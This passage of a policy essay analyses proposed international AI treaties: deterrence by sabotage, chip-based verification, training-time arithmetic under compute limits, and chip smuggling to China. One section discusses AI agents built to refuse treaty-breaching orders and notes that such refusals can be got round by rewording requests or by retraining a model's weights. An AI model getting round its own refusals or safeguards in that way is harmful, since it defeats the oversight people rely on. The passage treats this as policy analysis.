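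Critics such as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. They argue that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually and mostly in private, so a government may not know when to act. They add that sabotage may only delay a project. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never required perfect information, and that a government may hold back because it isn't sure how much its rival will tolerate.

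That reply is fair about threats of retaliation, which a country can carry out after an attack. Sabotage has to happen before the project succeeds, so waiting for certainty may leave a rival too late to act, while acting sooner risks attacking a harmless project. Fear of sabotage also gives governments a reason to hide and scatter their data centres, as Iran had reason to hide its nuclear work after the strikes of 2025. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by gathering chips into known facilities, where rivals can watch them and disable them if necessary. Each member would make itself easier to attack, a serious sacrifice that could make its promise more believable.

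### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi proposed that governments' AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, be built to refuse orders that would breach a particular treaty. A government that relied on such agents to write its training code and run its data centres would find it harder to start a forbidden training run, without anyone having to win a vote or launch an attack.

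Restrained AI agents would matter more if AI came to do most of the work, because a government can currently give a forbidden task to human engineers instead. Even then, rivals would need to know that the government really used restrained agents and kept no unrestrained copies.

Refusals are also unreliable. Scher and colleagues note that people can fairly easily word requests so that current models do what their developers tried to prevent. A government with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could also train the model to stop refusing, which may take far less than the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring would begin.

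Somebody also has to decide what the treaty means. An agent that followed Russia's view of the snapback would approve an arms shipment to Iran, while one that followed Britain's view would refuse it. Treaty-following agents could be quite good at stopping officials from breaking a treaty by mistake or without permission, but they seem much less likely to stop a government that has decided to break it.

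### The risks of war and of authoritarian abuse

A treaty that permits attacks on data centres might cause a war instead of preventing one. Scher and colleagues answer that governments will claim a right to stop threats to their survival whatever a treaty says. They think stating the threat of attack openly makes it a better deterrent and lets the treaty limit the use of force. MIRI adds that inspections and a process for disputes would give governments alternatives to force.

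They are right that governments don't need such a clause, since the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites without one. But the clause would make an attack easier to justify, because every member would have accepted in advance that force can be legitimate, and the attacker would judge the evidence. The draft also doesn't require data centres to be built away from cities. Scher and colleagues say that many are already near cities and that a member could probably shut one down without much harm to people nearby. That may be true of a cyberattack, but it is much less likely to be true of an air strike.

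The research restrictions carry a different risk, which is that monitoring could easily spread to more people. Governments would monitor the jobs of people who had worked in restricted fields, interview them and punish those who broke the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, but about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

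They admit that a government could abuse these powers but think the present course is more dangerous. Without a treaty, they argue, a company may build a superintelligence that obeys its owners and gives one to ten people power that nobody can check. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries as safeguards.

This is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts it is coming would be accepting more surveillance now to prevent a tyranny that may never arise. Control by several countries would at first mean control by the United States and China. The draft forbids members to retaliate against whistleblowers and requires them to offer asylum. But if China imprisoned a researcher who had revealed a secret project, the complaint would go to the council, where China could block any ruling.

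## Whether violations of an AI training limit could be detected and stopped in time

Scher and colleagues propose that a government accused of training a forbidden model should have five days to respond. A data centre with 10,000 AI chips could finish a banned training run in about three days. Other governments would therefore have to discover the run almost as soon as it began, or find the chips beforehand.

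### Why the limits are tied to chips

Training a large model takes data, skilled researchers and a great deal of computation. Data and ideas are easy to copy and hard to count, but computation needs physical chips, which very few companies can make. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of factories producing cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20, so inspectors could plausibly watch all of them.

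AI chips also use a lot of electricity. A facility with the capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes. Sales records can show who bought the chips, and most of the buyers are in the United States. According to *AI chips*, by the industry research organisation Epoch AI, 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is there and about 10 percent is in China.

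Inspectors need to know what chips are being used for, as well as how many there are and where they are. The same chips can train a new model or run an old one, and most proposals would let people keep running old ones.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check that declared chips are used as their owner claims and that nobody is using a large undeclared stock.

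| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they run | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that a rival may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, and inspectors rerun part of the declared work | Needs a separate computing cluster that both sides trust |
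| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each government's agencies investigate | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Any one layer of verification could in principle verify compliance alone, but several together make cheating much riskier. If each layer caught half of all violations, three fully independent layers would catch 88 percent and six would catch 98 percent (1 − 0.5⁶). Real layers can fail together, though. For example, whistleblowing and interviews both become less useful if only a few loyal people know about a project.

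At first, governments might have only the three layers that rely on people, which Baker and colleagues think could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect that states could get around the chip features and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress on them. Their study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it leaves out a three-day run on 10,000 chips.

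Scher and Thiergart examine how governments could locate AI chips, check that known chips aren't carrying out a large training run, and check that safety tests are genuine, for instance that the model a government submits is the one it uses. Many of the best technical tools don't exist yet, but physical access can often replace them. If governments let them in, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras now. Chips that securely report their own location are at least two years away.

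Scher and Thiergart assume that the major powers strongly want to cooperate, and they leave enforcement out of scope. That is reasonable for a technical study, but even excellent verification wouldn't stop a violation by itself, as the openly broken arms embargo on Libya showed.

### Finding undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three parts: keeping monitored facilities within the limit, bringing every new chip into a monitored facility, and finding undeclared existing chips. They think governments could manage the first two today, because in the worst case they could shut a facility down or halt chip production. Finding undeclared chips is harder, and gets harder as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

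Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming the companies. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough to fill 100 facilities of 10,000 chips each.

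These inventories contain sizeable errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake that had inflated its ownership figures by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the total. That is about as many chips as Koopmanschap and Barten think might be missing. Governments that can legally demand records should produce more accurate counts than researchers using public sources.

An inspector can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had traced only 15 percent of the chips to specific facilities, although it was looking only for large sites.

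Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can detect most data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They base this on one public analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. But if a government is actively hiding a site, they can't rule out one with as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents.

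Smaller sites are also harder to pick out because there are many more innocent sites like them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Suppose one of 10,000 sites is breaking the limit, and a test detects 90 percent of violators but wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent sites. It would flag about 100 innocent sites, so each flagged site would have less than a 1 percent chance of being the violator. Inspectors could visit all the flagged sites, but a government that bombed one of them would almost certainly hit an innocent site.

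Koopmanschap and Barten say explicitly that they don't analyse how governments should respond after detecting a violation, or what response would deter one.

### How long a forbidden run would take

Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and that training uses 40 percent of that speed. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, would then take *N* chips

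10²⁴ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × *N*) = 2.5 × 10⁹ / *N* seconds.

That is about 3 days on 10,000 chips, 29 days on 1,000 and 5 years on 16, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored. Scher and colleagues give only two years for 16 chips because they assume 50 percent utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which doubles the speed. On their assumptions, 10,000 chips would finish in little more than a day.

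States have rarely agreed on a response so quickly. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council took four days to ban trade and almost four months to authorise force. Even the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran took 30 days. The draft AI agreement allows six days in total for an answer and access to the site. Even if the council approved the inspection at once, inspectors might arrive three days after the 10,000 chips had finished the training run.

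A late response also achieves less, because by then the violator has a trained model, a file that it can copy and move. Bombing the data centre would no longer destroy the model, though it could limit how many copies the violator could run. In the two-state model of restraint, this is the case in which the cheater keeps part of its advantage after the others respond.

The comparison is a little unfair to governments, because training is only the last step. A country first has to gather the chips, house them and power them, which would normally take months. If a rival discovered the site at that stage, it would have time to demand an inspection or organise sanctions.

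Passing the limit wouldn't necessarily make a model dangerous either. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they think it is below the level at which current methods produce dangerous models. Some of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Such a run would take 10,000 chips about eight years, and 100,000 chips more than nine months. Governments would have much longer to notice it, but whoever completed it might already have a dangerous model. With a low limit, a violator can break the rule quickly but may still be far from a decisive advantage, though nobody knows how far.

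The 10,000 chips would take seven hours to reach the draft's lower limit for further training of existing models, and the model they were improving would already be capable.

Declared data centres also need very close monitoring. One way to do this is to add up the hours their chips could have worked and subtract the hours that inspectors have verified. To rule out a violation, the remaining hours must be too few for a banned run. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and the 10²⁴ FLOP run needs about 694,000, or 0.8 percent of them. Even if inspectors verified 99 percent of the chip-hours, the remaining 876,000 would be enough for a banned run.

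### When less computation is enough

Scher and colleagues assume that training becomes three times as efficient each year, a figure that comes from a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023 by Anson Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That range corresponds to a yearly efficiency gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

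After two years, a threefold yearly gain makes training nine times as efficient. A developer could then produce a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP with about 1.1 × 10²³. The training times would be:

| Yearly gain | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 days | 29 days | 5 years |
| 1.8-fold for two years | 21 hours | 9 days | 18 months |
| 3-fold for two years | 8 hours | 3 days | 7 months |
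| 5.3-fold for two years | 2.5 hours | 1 day | 2 months |

With the threefold gain, about 110 chips could do in a month what now takes 1,000. They would need about a tenth of a megawatt, far below the size that satellites can reliably detect.

To preserve the same protection after two years, the treaty's governing council would have to cut the training limit to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP and the exemption for small clusters from 16 chips to about two. Inspectors would then have to monitor many more people, most of them with no interest in superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warn that if the trend continued for long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

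Progress also includes sudden jumps that the average doesn't show. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, roughly two years' worth of progress. A government that secretly made a similar discovery could gain a lead without acquiring more chips.

Small clusters may gain less than this arithmetic implies. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued that much of the past improvement came from methods that help most at large scale, and that progress for small models had been far slower than others assumed. If they are right, the table shows the times for 16 chips falling too fast. But two years of slower progress would still shorten the warning time, and the limits are supposed to last for decades.

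### Ways to regain warning time

Scher and colleagues' draft restricts research into more efficient training and requires monitored runs to use only approved methods, which gives inspectors a chance to notice a forbidden technique. If these rules cut the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to 1.3-fold, then after two years 1,000 chips would need about 17 days instead of 3. This would help a good deal, but research is harder to inspect than a data centre, and nobody can make people forget a method they have learned. Interviewing researchers would also reveal less if AI systems did more of the research.

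Tracking new chips looks more practical. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and the draft would halt production at any factory where they couldn't. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so untracked chips would soon be a small share of the world's total. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger still depends on the number of untracked chips rather than their share. A thousand of them can finish the example run in 29 days.

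None of these measures stops a government from breaking the treaty openly. It could expel the inspectors and train a model on its declared chips. With 100,000 chips, a 10²⁴ FLOP run would take about seven hours, which is too little time for anyone to act.

Governments could slow such a run by severely limiting the data that can pass between small groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, but training across the groups would be very inefficient. Scher and Thiergart think verification and enforcement should make a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. At that rate, a run that needed three days on 10,000 chips would take more than nine months. The limits would have to be difficult to remove, since a government that had expelled the inspectors would try to remove them.

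Governments could also destroy much of the existing stock and close the factories. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence, giving others plenty of time to intervene. They chose not to require this because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. The United States would also have to give up much more than China, since it has about seven times as much of the recently added capacity, according to Epoch AI's figures.

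### The record of US chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to try to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for a chip-authorisation system, points out that the controls restrict sales but don't verify where the chips end up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise criticises the controls for relying on an ability to check how buyers use the chips without providing it.

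Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing capacity. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If 1 percent of the central estimate, about 6,600 H100-equivalents, were gathered in one place, those chips could finish the example run in under five days.

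Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. It started with indictments and news investigations, which alleged that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a central estimate of about 530,000. It also estimated how many sellers were trading in China and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates are reassuringly close, but both have wide ranges. Most of the uncertainty in the first estimate comes from the share of smuggled chips that has been detected, which Epoch AI puts at between 10 and 80 percent.

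Other evidence suggests smuggling on a large scale. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock sellers claimed to have implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS (2025) called the data patchy and probably unreliable. In customs records for 2024 and 2025, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

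American prosecutors have brought several cases, usually long after the alleged shipments began:

- In August 2025 they charged two people over exports that allegedly started in October 2022, *5G CATS* reports.
- In November 2025 they charged four people with smuggling hundreds of Nvidia chips in an operation that reportedly began in 2023, according to Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*.
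- In March 2026 they charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer. The indictment says that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers at the direction of two of them, and that at least $510 million of servers went to China, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). The FBI says the defendants used bogus equipment to pass audits, so simply counting servers may not be a reliable check.
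- In October 2026 they arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian company, over more than $300 million of servers, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how slowly even one government can move. The US Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, after its monitoring systems flagged suspicious activity. American agents and Singaporean police inspected a site in June 2025. In November 2026 the US government announced a criminal investigation but no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. A supplier can sometimes respond much faster than a prosecutor. Nvidia had placed Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025.

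By 1 December 2026 the Commerce Department had said it would require licences for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for businesses headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Licences may make diversion harder, but they apply mainly when a chip is sold.

A treaty could work better than these controls, because China hasn't agreed to them and selling the smuggled chips isn't illegal there. If China joined, its own police could search for undeclared chips and its companies would have to register their chips. Owners of smuggled chips might still hide them for fear of prosecution in the United States, so negotiators would probably need to offer an amnesty. But if the Chinese government wanted to cheat, its police wouldn't help, and the United States would again have to find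 the chips from outside China.
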